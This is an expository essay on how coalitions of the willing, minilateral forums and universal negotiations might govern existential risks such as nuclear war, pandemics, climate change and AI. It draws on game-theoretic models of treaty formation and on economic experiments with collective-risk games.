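# Coalitions of the Willing and the Global Governance of Existential Risks

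## The claim, its rivals and how to test them

Global governance is the loose collection of treaties, international organisations, informal groups of states and private bodies through which countries manage their common affairs. No world government oversees it. Most of it concerns routine matters such as trade, shipping and public health, but a small part deals with dangers to humanity as a whole: nuclear war, engineered diseases, extreme climate change and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence.

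Global governance of existential risks is thin. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) mapped the rules risk by risk. It found international law on nuclear weapons and climate change, usually without strong enforcement, and almost none on catastrophic uses of AI. No central body has the power to foresee such risks or coordinate a response. Some of this unevenness is hard to defend. At the time of the survey, in 2019, the organisation behind the chemical weapons treaty had around 500 staff and a budget of about €70 million a year, while the biological weapons treaty had a support unit of three people and no system for checking compliance.

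People who work on existential risks broadly agree that the world needs stronger institutions, but they disagree about how such institutions come into being. One popular view is that they usually start small, with a few willing states, a campaign or an international agency, and that general agreement comes later, if at all. If that's right, a foundation or foreign ministry with limited money should back the pioneers rather than wait for every government to agree. Otherwise, the money may go to small clubs that the dangerous states ignore.

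### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) counted all-out nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union as an example. It did not count a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, which might destroy cities but would not permanently end humanity's prospects. Global catastrophic risk is a wider category that covers any risk of severe harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity could recover. Rhodes and Kemp set the threshold at the loss of a tenth of the world's population. Philosophers still disagree about the details, and Greaves surveys the competing definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, but the same treaties and agencies mostly have to deal with both kinds of risk.

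A coalition of the willing is a group of states, sometimes with companies or campaigners, that acts without waiting for general agreement. The 2003 invasion of Iraq gave the phrase a bad reputation, but most such coalitions are more routine. The Combined Maritime Forces, a naval partnership against terrorism, grew from 12 countries in 2001 to 34 by 2021. Each member decides how much to contribute.

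Minilateral talks are talks among a few chosen states. According to Stewart Patrick's *The New "New Multilateralism"* (2015), the political economist Miles Kahler coined the word in 1992. Patrick's examples include the Major Economies Forum, a gathering of the seventeen largest emitters of greenhouse gases. Universal negotiations, such as the UN climate conferences, are open to every state. They are usually held under the United Nations and often require consensus, which lets a handful of governments block the result.

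A minilateral forum chooses countries because they matter to the problem, while a coalition of the willing accepts any country that volunteers. A forum of the seventeen largest emitters, for example, selects its members for their emissions, whether or not they are willing to act. Some groups fit both descriptions, and writers often use the terms interchangeably, but much of the disagreement among supporters of small groups stems from this difference.

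### What supporters of small beginnings claim

The boldest version is in *Fixing Things Faster*, an undated blog post by the British charity One World Trust. The post proposes "accelerated global action", in which any agency, state or even individual may start work on a critical problem, gather support along the way, and seek the endorsement of the UN General Assembly or a world conference at the end instead of the beginning. They would act within a set of principles meant to prevent another Iraq War. According to the post, independent actors or small groups pioneered all changes in global governance, from the Red Cross in 1863 to the Sustainable Development Goals in 2015.

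The claim that all institutions begin with pioneers is close to true by definition, because somebody always moves first. The post's most impressive example, the United Nations, supports the opposing view just as well. The UN did begin with a coalition of 26 states in 1942, and 51 states founded it, but the 26 included the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China, and they were fighting a world war. One World Trust itself lists the UN elsewhere in the post as a case of governments acting after a crisis. To be testable, the claim would have to be that small groups, with no crisis to help them and no great power behind them at the start, have built institutions that later drew in the states that mattered.

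Sam Daws, a former UN official, comes closer to that. He wrote *How to save the world* (2019) for Together First, a campaign network that wanted to know why earlier plans to reform global governance had achieved so little. He argues that good plans already exist for most global catastrophic risks, but conflicts over interests, priorities and money hold them up. He sees political will as "not a fixed constant" and says that "smart coalitions" of NGOs, businesses, local leaders and citizens can shift it at key moments if they work discreetly with sympathetic foreign ministries and allies inside the UN secretariat.

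Daws offers four campaigns as proof: one on how the UN chooses its Secretary-General, Make Poverty History, the coalition for an International Criminal Court, and the campaign against landmines. He credits Make Poverty History with helping to incubate the Millennium Development Goals, which is odd, since the goals date from 2000 and the campaign from 2005. More important, he presents all four as successes and doesn't say how many similar coalitions failed, so the list shows that the method can work but not how often.

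Daws is also more cautious than his summary suggests. He warns against scrapping existing institutions and replacing them with "coalitions of the willing", because cooperation between states has been declining since about 2015 and any replacement would probably have less support. He wants coalitions to push the existing system along. The Global Challenges Foundation, the Swedish philanthropy that funded his report, takes a similar position today. In *Reflections from GCF*, the conclusion to the foundation's 2026 report on catastrophic risks, Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape describe some institutions adapting from within while new networks try out alternatives beside them. Their programme includes support for coalitions of the willing and reform of the UN Charter, and they treat fairness and representation as practical requirements for legitimacy.

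Moisés Naím proposed a different sort of group in *Minilateralism* (2009), an essay for *Foreign Policy*. He called the attempt to get nearly 200 countries to agree a "fool's errand" and wanted instead to bring together the smallest number of countries that could have the largest effect on a given problem. He argued that the G20's members could strike a trade deal by themselves because they accounted for 85 per cent of the world economy. On climate, he noted that the top 20 polluters produced 75 per cent of greenhouse gases. His number for nuclear proliferation was 21, enough to include every nuclear-armed state, recognised or not, and several other powers with a stake. He answered the objection that this shuts out most of the world by saying that any country willing to follow the founders' rules could join later.

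The arithmetic measures how much of a problem a group controls, not whether its members want to solve it. The Major Economies Forum was almost exactly the climate group that Naím asked for, but by 2015 Patrick judged its achievements negligible. It mostly issued chair's summaries of its discussions.

Unlike Naím, who would not begin without the powerful states, Oliver Letwin, a former British cabinet minister, would go ahead even if the United States and China stayed away at first. In *Special purpose international collaboration*, Letwin (2023) proposes that willing states set up new bodies outside the UN, one for each problem, while leaving every existing institution intact. His most pressing case is a protocol on AI. He considers the initial absence of the two powers an acceptable drawback. He expects them to join eventually, partly because the rest of the world will be discussing the problem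 there and partly because neither would want the other to take part without it, though he admits that nobody can prove in advance that they would.

The claim also bundles together three routes that work in quite different ways.

A small group of states can bind itself, spend money and penalize outsiders. In 2003 the United States and a handful of like-minded countries launched the Proliferation Security Initiative to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction, and opened it to any state that accepted their principles.

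A civil-society campaign can't bind anyone. It can only make refusal more embarrassing, or supply arguments and drafts to governments already inclined to agree with it. The landmine campaign led to the Ottawa Convention, which entered into force in 1999, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has since copied that campaign's lobbying methods to oppose autonomous weapons.

An international agency has expertise and the power to call meetings, and it sometimes acts before its member states have asked for much. For example, the World Health Organization and the World Bank set up the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board to check how ready the world is for outbreaks. But an agency depends on its members for funding, and Daws notes that states have been reluctant to fund analysts who might criticise them.

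Success on one of these routes is poor evidence that another will work. For example, campaigners got a treaty on landmines, but an agency head can infer very little from that about what she can start on her own authority.

### Three rival accounts

On the crisis account, institutions change when something has gone badly wrong. Patrick argues that a major policy failure loosens attachment to the old orthodoxy, opens officials to new ideas and creates the will to act on them. The conferences at Dumbarton Oaks and Bretton Woods, which designed the UN and the postwar financial system, followed the Depression and took place during the Second World War. After the credit crunch of 2007, frightened governments raised the G20 to a meeting of leaders, created a Financial Stability Board and agreed on tougher capital rules for banks. Then economies recovered unevenly, governments' interests diverged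 and reform lost momentum. On this view, a coalition that presses for reform in quiet times is mostly wasting its effort.

Others think the great powers matter most. The postwar international order was built in the 1940s, at the height of American primacy, and Patrick judges the November 2014 accord between China and the United States to be the most promising climate agreement up to 2015. He doubts that flexible small groups can do much when states strongly disagree, and he thinks no number of them could make up for a clash of interests like the one between Russia and the West over Crimea. Rhodes and Kemp describe a case where the problem was lack of interest instead. UN talks on autonomous weapons had produced nothing by the time of their survey, and they point to the great powers' indifference.

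The case for universal negotiation rests on bargaining and authority. In a forum with every state and every subject on the table, diplomats can trade a concession on counter-terrorism for one on development aid. Patrick points out that this gets harder when each problem has its own separate club. Universal bodies also give new norms an authority that small groups can't. Daws argues that GAVI, a partnership of governments and companies that supplies vaccines, can do its work only because all states have agreed on the International Health Regulations, even though it looks like a success for nimble coalitions. Even Naím, in his complaint, credits universal or near-universal talks with producing the World Trade Organization in 1994, with 123 countries, and the extension of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 1995, with 185.

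These accounts are easier to combine than their supporters tend to admit. The economist Milton Friedman, whom Daws quotes, thought that what governments do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". A small coalition may spend a decade drafting, testing and gathering allies before a crisis gives it the chance to get its proposals adopted. A great power may found the coalition itself, as with the Proliferation Security Initiative. A universal forum may adopt what a few states worked out earlier. So evidence for the claim has to show that the coalition made a difference that the crisis, the great power or the universal forum would not have made without it, not just that there was a coalition somewhere in an institution's past.

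### Five questions

The same five questions can go to any case, whichever account its admirers prefer.

1. Who started it? A group that a great power convened in the middle of a war is weak evidence for what willing middle powers can do.

2. Who joined later, and did the states that create the risk join? A membership count can flatter. The growth of the Combined Maritime Forces from 12 to 34 says little by itself, because membership commits a country to no particular effort.

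3. Did behaviour change? The technical word is depth: how far an agreement makes states do what they would not have done anyway. A treaty can attract members by asking nothing of them.

4. Did it last? Starting small may help here. Patrick observes that when founders set the terms and newcomers have to accept them, the original mandate is more likely to survive enlargement.

5. By what right did it act? Legitimacy can mean an actual right to make rules for others or a widespread belief that a body has that right, and a coalition may have either without the other. Supporters of small groups have tended to hurry past this. Opinio Juris' *Debating “Minilateralism”* (2009), a post on an international law blog, complained that Naím and the bloggers who answered him had all but ignored norms and legality. The usual reply, as Carnegie Council's *Is Multilateralism Dead* (2013) summarises it, is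 that an undemocratic deal on climate change beats no deal.

### Why existential risks make the test harder

Governments learned to handle epidemics, industrial accidents and financial crashes by suffering them repeatedly. Bostrom argues that existential risks can't be handled this way because nobody would get to learn from the first failure. Protection therefore has to rest on foresight and a willingness to make sacrifices in advance, and institutions that grew out of experience with lesser dangers may be inadequate.

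This is most damaging to the crisis account. One World Trust rejects waiting for a crisis because the alarm would come too late, and Bostrom writes that waiting for a demonstration of the danger "might itself be the end". But this doesn't apply to every existential risk, because some also come in smaller forms. A pandemic that kills millions could frighten governments into preparing for a far worse one, and the crisis account would then hold, as it did in 2008. The account fails when the first disaster leaves no chance to recover, and nobody knows in advance which risks are like that.

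The evidence is also limited, because every institution available for study dealt with a danger that humanity survived. Landmines, ozone and bank capital have to stand in for existential risks. They are imperfect substitutes, mainly because of holdouts, the states that stay outside an agreement and so weaken it. Bostrom contrasts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, where leaky enforcement may be good enough, with self-replicating machines that could consume the biosphere, where a single breach could kill everyone. If most countries ban a technology of the second sort and a few carry on, the ban adds little safety. Paying the holdouts to sign may not work either, since each has reason to bargain for more. Bostrom argues that a coalition should press them to join and, in the extreme case, use force. Neither Daws nor Letwin proposes anything close to this, and it makes the fifth question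 much more urgent.

Coalitions may also grow too slowly. Naím and Letwin both count on outsiders joining later, and the Combined Maritime Forces took twenty years to reach 34 members. That pace may be fine for a slow danger, but if a technology moves from laboratory to misuse in a few years, a coalition could be growing well and still be too late to prevent the misuse.

Holdouts hardly matter in defending against asteroids, because a few capable states can protect everybody by finding and deflecting one. National space agencies and research institutes do most of this work, and the international group that plans deflection missions admits only those able to contribute to one. By contrast, if a few capable states give up a dangerous line of research, they may protect nobody if a rival carries on.

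## What formal models say about small groups

Since the 1960s, economists have studied why people who would all gain from a joint effort often fail to make it. Their models reduce the problem to a few numbers, mainly the cost of acting and the benefit to everyone when somebody acts, and then calculate who would act out of self-interest. These models cannot predict what a real government will do, but they help show when a small group can form and when it can grow. The conditions for forming and growing are different, so a successful start may not lead to general agreement.

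### The smallest group that gains

Free riding means enjoying the benefit of others' efforts without contributing. It is tempting when a benefit, such as a stable climate, reaches everybody whether or not they contributed. Mancur Olson, an American economist, argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that self-interested people in a large group won't supply such a benefit unless somebody forces them to or offers them a separate reward for taking part. He thought a small group might supply it, because each member gets a larger share of the benefit and the others notice when one stops contributing. The easiest case is what Olson called a privileged group, in which a single member gains so much that it would provide the whole benefit alone. The other members can then free ride, and Olson wrote of an "exploitation of the great by the small".

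Olson left open how small a group had to be. Thomas Schelling, an economist who later won the Nobel Prize, got closer to an answer using the example of ice hockey. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) begins with a Boston player who had suffered a severe head injury. Even after that injury, *Newsweek* reported, players would not choose to wear helmets, some out of vanity and others because they feared a disadvantage on the ice. Yet according to a *Taipei Times* article (2005) about Schelling's 1978 book, *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, players voting in secret almost always favour a rule that makes everyone wear one.

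A hockey league can impose a rule on players who voted against it. No comparable authority exists over states, so they need to know how many volunteers would be enough. Schelling called this number k, the size of the smallest group whose members are better off acting together than if nobody acted, even though everyone else carries on as before.

### Ten states

In a simple model, ten identical states face a shared danger. Acting costs a state 7 and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 2. No state will act alone, since it would end up 5 worse off. If all ten act, each receives 20 at a cost of 7 and is 13 better off, for a total gain of 130.

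Three states acting together would each receive 6 and pay 7, so they would lose. Four would each receive 8 and pay 7, for a gain of 1, so k is four. A fifth state already receives 8 without paying. If it joined, it would receive 10 and pay 7, keeping only 3, so it stays out. The other five outsiders face the same choice and also stay out. None of the four members leaves, because the remaining three would then lose by acting and would stop. The total gain is 52, with 1 for each of the four members and 8 for each of the six outsiders. This is better than nothing, but well under half of what was possible.

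Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, developed the theory behind this arithmetic. When no outside authority can enforce an agreement, it lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that no member can gain by leaving and the others would carry out their threats against a member that left. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded from two models that these agreements can do little when many countries share the resource. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, then formally proved Olson's conjecture for a simple family of cases, which includes the ten states. In these cases, the size of the group settles at the next whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. For the ten states, 7 divided by 2 is 3.5, so the group has four members. The number of countries that can cooperate fully depends on the problem. Three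 are already too many in one of Barrett's examples, but 150 can manage it in another.

Barrett argues that even though governments meet year after year, all ten couldn't sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate against any state that stops contributing, because they wouldn't carry out the threat. Suppose all ten act and one cheats for a year. To punish it, the other nine would have to stop acting for the next year while the cheat made amends by acting alone. Each of the nine would then receive 2, instead of the 13 it could have by forgiving and starting again. The cheat knows they will therefore forgive it. In a group of four, forgiving is worth 1 and punishing is worth 2, so the threat is believable. The limit on group size is therefore four again.

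Barrett's least welcome result appears when the cost changes. In this table, each state that acts still gives all ten a benefit of 2.

| Cost of acting | States that act | World's gain | World's gain if all ten acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 34 | 170 |
| 7 | 4 | 52 | 130 |
| 13 | 7 | 49 | 70 |
| 19 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In a model with ten states, all ten cooperate only when there is hardly anything to gain. When cooperation would be worth most, only two states act, and the world gets a fifth of what it could have had. Broad membership may therefore mean that an agreement requires little. A text published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, raises this doubt about the 1992 conventions on climate and biodiversity. About 150 countries signed each of them, perhaps because the conventions only codified what those countries would have done anyway.

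In one version of his model, Barrett assumes that every signatory complies fully. For problems like the one above, this doesn't make the group any larger, because states are still free not to sign.

Barrett notes that if countries decide one after another, the early ones all stay out, which contradicts the idea of pioneers. With ten states, the first six refuse because they know the last four will then find it worthwhile to act. Moving early is an advantage in this model because it lets a selfish state leave the work to others. A government that volunteers first must therefore have some other reason. It may have more at stake than the rest, or voters who want it to act. Or it may believe that its example will change what the others stand to gain, which could happen in a few ways.

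### Penalties and critical mass

Now let each member of the group impose a cost of 1 on each outsider, for instance by taxing its exports. With four members, an outsider receives 8 and loses 4, for a net 4. Joining would leave it with only 3, so it stays out and the group stays at four. With six members, an outsider receives 12 and loses 6, for a net 6. If it joins as the seventh member, it receives 14 and pays 7, for a net 7, so it joins. This increases the advantage of joining for the remaining three, and the group grows to ten.

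The two cases differ only in the size of the founding group. Economists and sociologists call the number of members beyond which the remaining states are better off joining a critical mass. Here the critical mass is five members, since an outsider then ends up with 5 whether it joins or not.

Penalties do harm if they don't persuade any outsiders to join. In the group of four, the members still gain 1 each, but the six outsiders now get 4 each instead of 8, and the world's total gain drops from 52 to 28. This assumes that penalties bring no benefit to the states that impose them, which isn't true of tariffs. So a club that expects to stay below its critical mass would do better without penalties.

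A group of four could make joining worthwhile in several ways. A newcomer gives up 7 and gets back 2 from its own action, so joining leaves it 5 worse off unless it also escapes penalties, which must total more than 5. If each member could inflict a penalty of 1.5 instead of 1, four members would be enough. One very large state might also be enough, if losing access to its market hurt as much as losing access to several ordinary ones. This gives some support to the view that great powers matter most, because they have more to withhold even if they care no more about the danger than other states do.

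Outsiders can also coordinate. A state that joins the group of four alone gets 3 instead of 4, but if two join together, each gets 5. Treaties can support this with a standard clause that delays their entry into force until a certain number of states have ratified. If that number is six, the fifth state to ratify isn't bound until a sixth does. Barrett thinks that in most treaties such clauses help states coordinate rather than deter free riders, because membership usually ends up well above the minimum.

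Falling costs can also create a critical mass, even without penalties. Suppose each additional member cuts every member's cost of acting by 1, down to a minimum of 1, because firms get better at making the equipment. Three states can then start, since each would receive 6 and pay 5. A fourth would still stay out, because it would have to pay 4 for an extra benefit of 2. But once six have joined, the next pays 1 for the same 2, and the rest join without any pressure. To get from three members to six, someone has to cover what the fourth and fifth states lose by joining, which is only 3 in this example, and add a little to persuade the sixth. This is probably the best theoretical case for a foundation or a middle power to back pioneers. It holds only if early action makes later action cheaper, which is plausible for clean energy or vaccines but much less so for a promise to abstain from something.

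### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the Yale climate economist William Nordhaus put realistic numbers on the idea of penalties. He began with what countries do when left alone. Each tonne of carbon dioxide does damage all over the world, but a self-interested government counts only the damage to its own country, so it sets a carbon price far below the worldwide damage. He estimates that the average price across countries is about 12 per cent of the efficient level.

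In Nordhaus's simplest model, letting countries form coalitions does little to raise the carbon price. Ten identical countries form five pairs, and the average price reaches only a fifth of the efficient level. As a coalition grows, its members take account of more damage and agree on a higher price, so each has more to gain by dropping out. Coalitions without penalties generally end up either small or shallow, which he calls the "small coalition paradox".

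Nordhaus's alternative is a club, a coalition that benefits only its members or penalises outsiders. Members would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge one flat tariff on everything they import from non-members. The tariff is flat because Nordhaus found that taxing only the carbon in each import, though it sounds fairer, gives countries little reason to join. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, so a tax on the carbon in its exports would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations.

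In one of his calculations, the other rich countries have joined a club with a carbon price of $25 a tonne. Without a tariff, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off staying out, but with a 4 per cent tariff it would be $44.1 billion a year better off joining. Most of the difference comes from the $36.7 billion it would gain by charging the tariff to the remaining outsiders, and the other $15.6 billion comes from avoiding the tariff.

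Nordhaus then simulated 15 regions of the world under four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no region joined the coalition at any carbon price. When he started the simulation with the original members of the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty without such penalties, their coalition collapsed every time. (In *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (Foreign Affairs, 2020), he made a similar criticism of the Paris accord, which also relies on voluntary commitments.) At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, a tariff of about 2 per cent was enough to bring in every region. At $50, a tariff of 5 per cent or more was needed to achieve over nine-tenths of the possible gain.

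The club failed when it required a carbon price of $100 a tonne. Even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring every country in, and with medium tariffs the average world carbon price was lower than when the club required only $50. A large country acting alone might charge $2.50 a tonne when the worldwide damage is $25, and $10 when it is $100. To join a $25 club it must raise its price by $22.50, and to join a $100 club by $90, and each further cut in emissions costs more than the last. But the tariff harms non-members just as much in both cases. Most countries therefore preferred to pay it, and the penalty was small because so few members were left to impose it.

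In other fields too, a penalty that is enough to win a modest concession may not win a large one, and some existential risks would require very large ones. A government that expects a dangerous technology to bring it military dominance may be willing to accept a tariff of a few per cent.

The successful simulations depend on two generous assumptions. First, Nordhaus assumes that countries amend trade law to permit the tariff and that outsiders never retaliate. If they did, the club could lose much of the tariff gain that makes joining attractive, and he warns that the danger to the trading system is serious. The second, less obvious assumption is in how his program finds a stable club. It picks random sets of regions and lets each set switch sides together whenever the switch would suit them. Outsiders can therefore cross a gap that would stop them if each decided alone, like the gap that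 stopped the group of four. So the simulations show that a large club could hold together once it existed, but not that a few willing states could build one. Nordhaus asks whether a club would begin with a grand conference or with a few countries that invite the rest, and replies that there are no clear answers.

### Starting with the keenest

The order of joining has hardly mattered so far because most of the examples use identical states. But real states differ in how much cooperation they want, and Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) start from this difference in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*. They observe that international organisations usually start with few members and grow, and argue that founders may have a good reason to plan this. If the keenest states begin alone and admit others later, in order of enthusiasm, they can end up with deeper cooperation than if they had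 invited everyone at the start. In open talks the reluctant states help write the rules, whereas latecomers, as Patrick also noted, have to accept the founders' terms.

Nordhaus modelled which carbon price each region would want the whole club to adopt, given worldwide damage of $25 a tonne. South Africa preferred $9, China $14, the United States $28 and the European Union $38. A region would generally accept up to about double its preferred price rather than have no agreement, so South Africa could hold the price to about $18 in talks that needed everyone's consent. If the European Union and Japan, which has the same preference, wrote the rules by themselves, they would choose $38. The United States could accept that, since its limit would be about $56.

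But China's limit would be near $28. The founders would get their demanding rules but deter the world's largest emitter from joining. This is the main objection to the sequential strategy, and it is strongest when the latecomers matter most. CEPR's *Global Action Without Global Governance* (2025), a report from a network of economists, recommends that coalitions of willing actors lead on climate and nature instead of waiting for consensus, and argues that success now depends on emerging and developing economies. If that's right, a few rich founders would be writing rules for the countries they most need, and those countries would have good reason to resent it.

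Founders can soften the terms, as Nordhaus would by exempting poor countries from his club's obligations until their incomes rise. Founders can also rely on penalties. If the tariff were high enough, China might join at $38 even though it would have preferred no club at all. It would then be following rules it had no part in making because refusing was too expensive.

Admitting members in a careful order doesn't solve free riding either. A latecomer will accept demanding rules to get something that only members have, such as access to a market. If it gets the benefit anyway, it can stay out and avoid the rules.

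### Different risks need different coalitions

The ten states faced a problem in which every contribution counted equally, but many dangers aren't like that. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that sometimes only the best individual effort matters, and sometimes only the worst. Barrett applied the idea to global problems in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) and added the case in which states must refrain from doing something. The right size for a coalition depends heavily on which of these cases it faces.

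One successful mission is enough to deflect an asteroid. If a mission cost 7 and protected ten states that each valued the protection at 2, no state would pay for it alone, but four could pay 1.75 each and come out ahead. The other six would be protected without paying, which wouldn't matter because a second mission would add little. A rich state that valued its own safety at more than 7 would launch the mission alone, as in Olson's privileged group. Other countries may still want a say, since a mission that went wrong could move the point of impact towards them.

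The worked example describes cases like greenhouse gases, where total effort counts. Four states out of ten do some good, and each new member adds to it. A partial coalition may not be enough to prevent extreme climate change. Nordhaus's model leaves out the possibility of a catastrophic threshold, a level of emissions beyond which damage becomes unlimited. He notes that several different combinations of countries could keep emissions below such a level. Such an arrangement might survive one country's departure, but not several countries joining and leaving.

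Hirshleifer illustrated the opposite extreme with a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds the sea wall along his own land. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the others are. Disease eradication is similar, since a virus that survives in one country can spread to the others again. Suppose each of the ten states receives 20 if all of them succeed and nothing otherwise, and doing its part still costs 7. Free riding disappears, because a state that shirks also loses its own benefit. But nine willing states achieve nothing without the tenth, and if each state has a 95 per cent chance of doing its part properly, the chance that all ten do is only 60 per cent.

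In practice the weakest participant is often a poor country or one at war. A tariff won't make its health service work, but money might. The nine other countries stand to gain 13 each if eradication succeeds, or 117 together, so it would be worth spending a good part of that on vaccinators in the tenth. A small coalition can do a great deal by funding the countries that lag behind, but it can't succeed by going ahead without them.

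Dangerous technology is the hardest case for a coalition that starts small, because every state able to use it has to hold back. How much a partial coalition achieves depends on how dangerous each remaining user is. Suppose ten states could each develop a technology, and each one that does has an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If all ten go ahead, the total risk is 40 per cent. If four abstain, it falls to about 26 per cent, a worthwhile reduction. But if each state's chance is 50 per cent, four abstentions reduce the total risk only from 99.9 to 98.4 per cent, and even if nine states abstain, the risk is still 50 per cent.

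States that can't develop the technology don't need to join, so the coalition may not have to be large. Naím's list of 21 countries for nuclear proliferation follows roughly this logic. But the list gets longer as the technology gets cheaper, and a coalition that includes every capable state today may include only half of them in ten years, even if no member leaves. This is a reason to sign up the other states early. A country with no prospect of building the technology gives up very little by promising not to, and it may ask for much more once it has a laboratory, an industry and military leaders who want the technology.

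Managing a single risk can also require several coalitions at once. In a pandemic, one successful vaccine could protect everybody, so a few countries with strong laboratories may be enough to develop it. Detecting the outbreak in time depends on the country with the poorest surveillance. If the danger is an engineered virus, every laboratory capable of making one has to refrain from doing so.

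## What experiments with people show

The models in the last section assume that everyone is rational and cares only about their own gain. Real people resent unfairness, misjudge each other and sometimes give more than they need to. Economists and biologists have tested how much this matters by putting students in similar situations and paying them according to the result. The stakes are small, but an experimenter can change one rule and keep everything else the same, which nobody can do with treaties.

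### Paying to avert a disaster

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes the best-known game. Students played in groups of six, and each started with €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay nothing, €2 or €4 into a joint account. If the account reached €120, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, everyone risked losing all of what they had left. An even split would cost each player €20.

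When the risk of losing everything was 90 per cent, half of the groups reached the target and the others only just missed it. At 50 per cent, one group in ten succeeded, and at 10 per cent none did.

The groups that failed at the lower risks had no financial incentive to succeed. At a 10 per cent risk, players in a group that paid nothing would keep €36 each on average, against €20 each if they all paid their fair share. At 50 per cent, they would average €20 either way. These results therefore give little reason to think that people would ignore a 10 per cent chance of extinction, where the loss would far exceed the cost of prevention. The failures at 90 per cent are more worrying, because players could expect to keep only €4 each if nobody paid, and half of the groups still fell short.

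A few willing players can also reach the target without the rest. If four players paid €30 each, they would each keep €10, which is better than the €4 they could expect if they paid nothing and the group failed. The other two would each keep all €40. Something like this often happens. In 2023, Milinski and Innocenti ran the 90 per cent version with 540 students in Nottingham for *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*. Some players consistently paid less than their share, and the fair players' best response was to cover the shortfall. The fair players earned little, while the free riders did very well. Groups failed when there were too many free riders for the others to cover.

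In two-thirds of these groups, players also lost money along the way whenever payments fell behind schedule. These groups paid more before each possible loss but then cut back again, and they reached the final target no more often than the other groups. This result counts against the crisis account, under which small disasters should teach people to prevent large ones. The test is only partial, because a real disaster can convince governments of a danger they had dismissed, whereas these players knew the risk from the start.

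Smaller groups may find it easier to cooperate. *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* describes an experiment in which nine players had to raise €180, either as a single group or in three groups of three. Elinor Ostrom was a political economist who favoured many overlapping centres of decision over a single one. Because the three small groups together included all nine players, the experiment is an argument for dividing up the work rather than for leaving most of the players out.

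### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to pay. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when players are unsure of the amount. They put 400 students in groups of ten and let them buy chips for a common pool. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid each group member €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

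Eight of the ten groups that knew both the threshold and the loss avoided disaster. In each of the other two, a single player broke a pledge. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, cooperation collapsed. Of 20 such groups, 16 bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding disaster. The other four had a chance of 20 per cent or less, and none of them avoided it.

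The threat was about equally large in every version, but the incentives differed. With a known threshold of 150, an equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. A player who withheld them when everyone else had paid would save at most €6 and lose €15. With an unknown threshold, each chip beyond the hundredth reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That was worth 15 cents to each player, or 20 cents with the ordinary benefit. A chip that cost €1 therefore brought the group €2, but its buyer lost 80 cents.

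When players knew the threshold, 98 per cent of them contributed at least what they had pledged, but when they did not know it, about four in five contributed less than their pledge. Groups that did not know the threshold proposed to buy about 167 chips on average and ended up with fewer than 80.

For most existential risks, nobody knows the threshold. For example, no scientist can say how many laboratories can work with dangerous viruses before one of them starts a pandemic. Agreement that a danger is real may then lead to ambitious declarations but little action. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people still cooperate somewhat more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is none. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives instead, through trade restrictions on outsiders or technical standards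 that become more useful as more countries adopt them.

A small coalition could not have reached the threshold in this game, even if the players had known what it was. Seven of the ten players together had only enough money to buy 140 chips.

### Whether the willing go ahead without the rest

None of these players could make a binding commitment. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, gave groups of four that option. In each of 20 rounds, every player received 20 points, and each point contributed to a common fund gave each of the four players 0.4 points. Players first said whether they were willing to be bound to contribute all 20 points. The volunteers then learned how many of them there were and voted on whether to go ahead, which required a unanimous vote.

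If three players volunteered and went ahead, each would earn about 23 points instead of the 20 they would get if nobody contributed. The fourth player would earn 44. Barrett's models predict that self-interested players would form this group of three. But groups of three volunteers went ahead only 23 per cent of the time. When all four players volunteered, they went ahead 69 per cent of the time, and 94 per cent in the last five rounds.

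In a second version, each contributed point was worth 0.65 points to every player, so even two members could profit. Groups of two or three went ahead a little over a third of the time, and groups of four did so 91 per cent of the time.

So players often turned down a deal that would have left them better off because someone else would have gained more. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unfairness. It may also have been a tactic, since the same four people met 20 times and a refusal could push the fourth player to join in the next round. Either way, the refusals are a problem for the idea that small coalitions grow. Binding groups did become more common over time, but only because more groups included all four players.

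In *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) repeated the experiment with 308 students in groups of four, eight and twelve. They set the payoffs so that, at every size, a binding group was profitable if half of the players joined. Binding groups formed in 39 per cent of rounds with four players, 15 per cent with eight and 11 per cent with twelve.

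About a fifth of the players who faced the choice always voted against going ahead when most but not all of the group had volunteered. In groups of every size, these players almost always voted yes when everyone had volunteered. One such player was enough to block the rest, and the share of groups with at least one rose from 42 per cent in groups of four to 90 per cent in groups of twelve. Refusing to proceed was also a less effective tactic in larger groups. After a failed vote, players who had stayed out volunteered in the next round 45 per cent of the time in groups of four, but only 28 per cent in larger groups.

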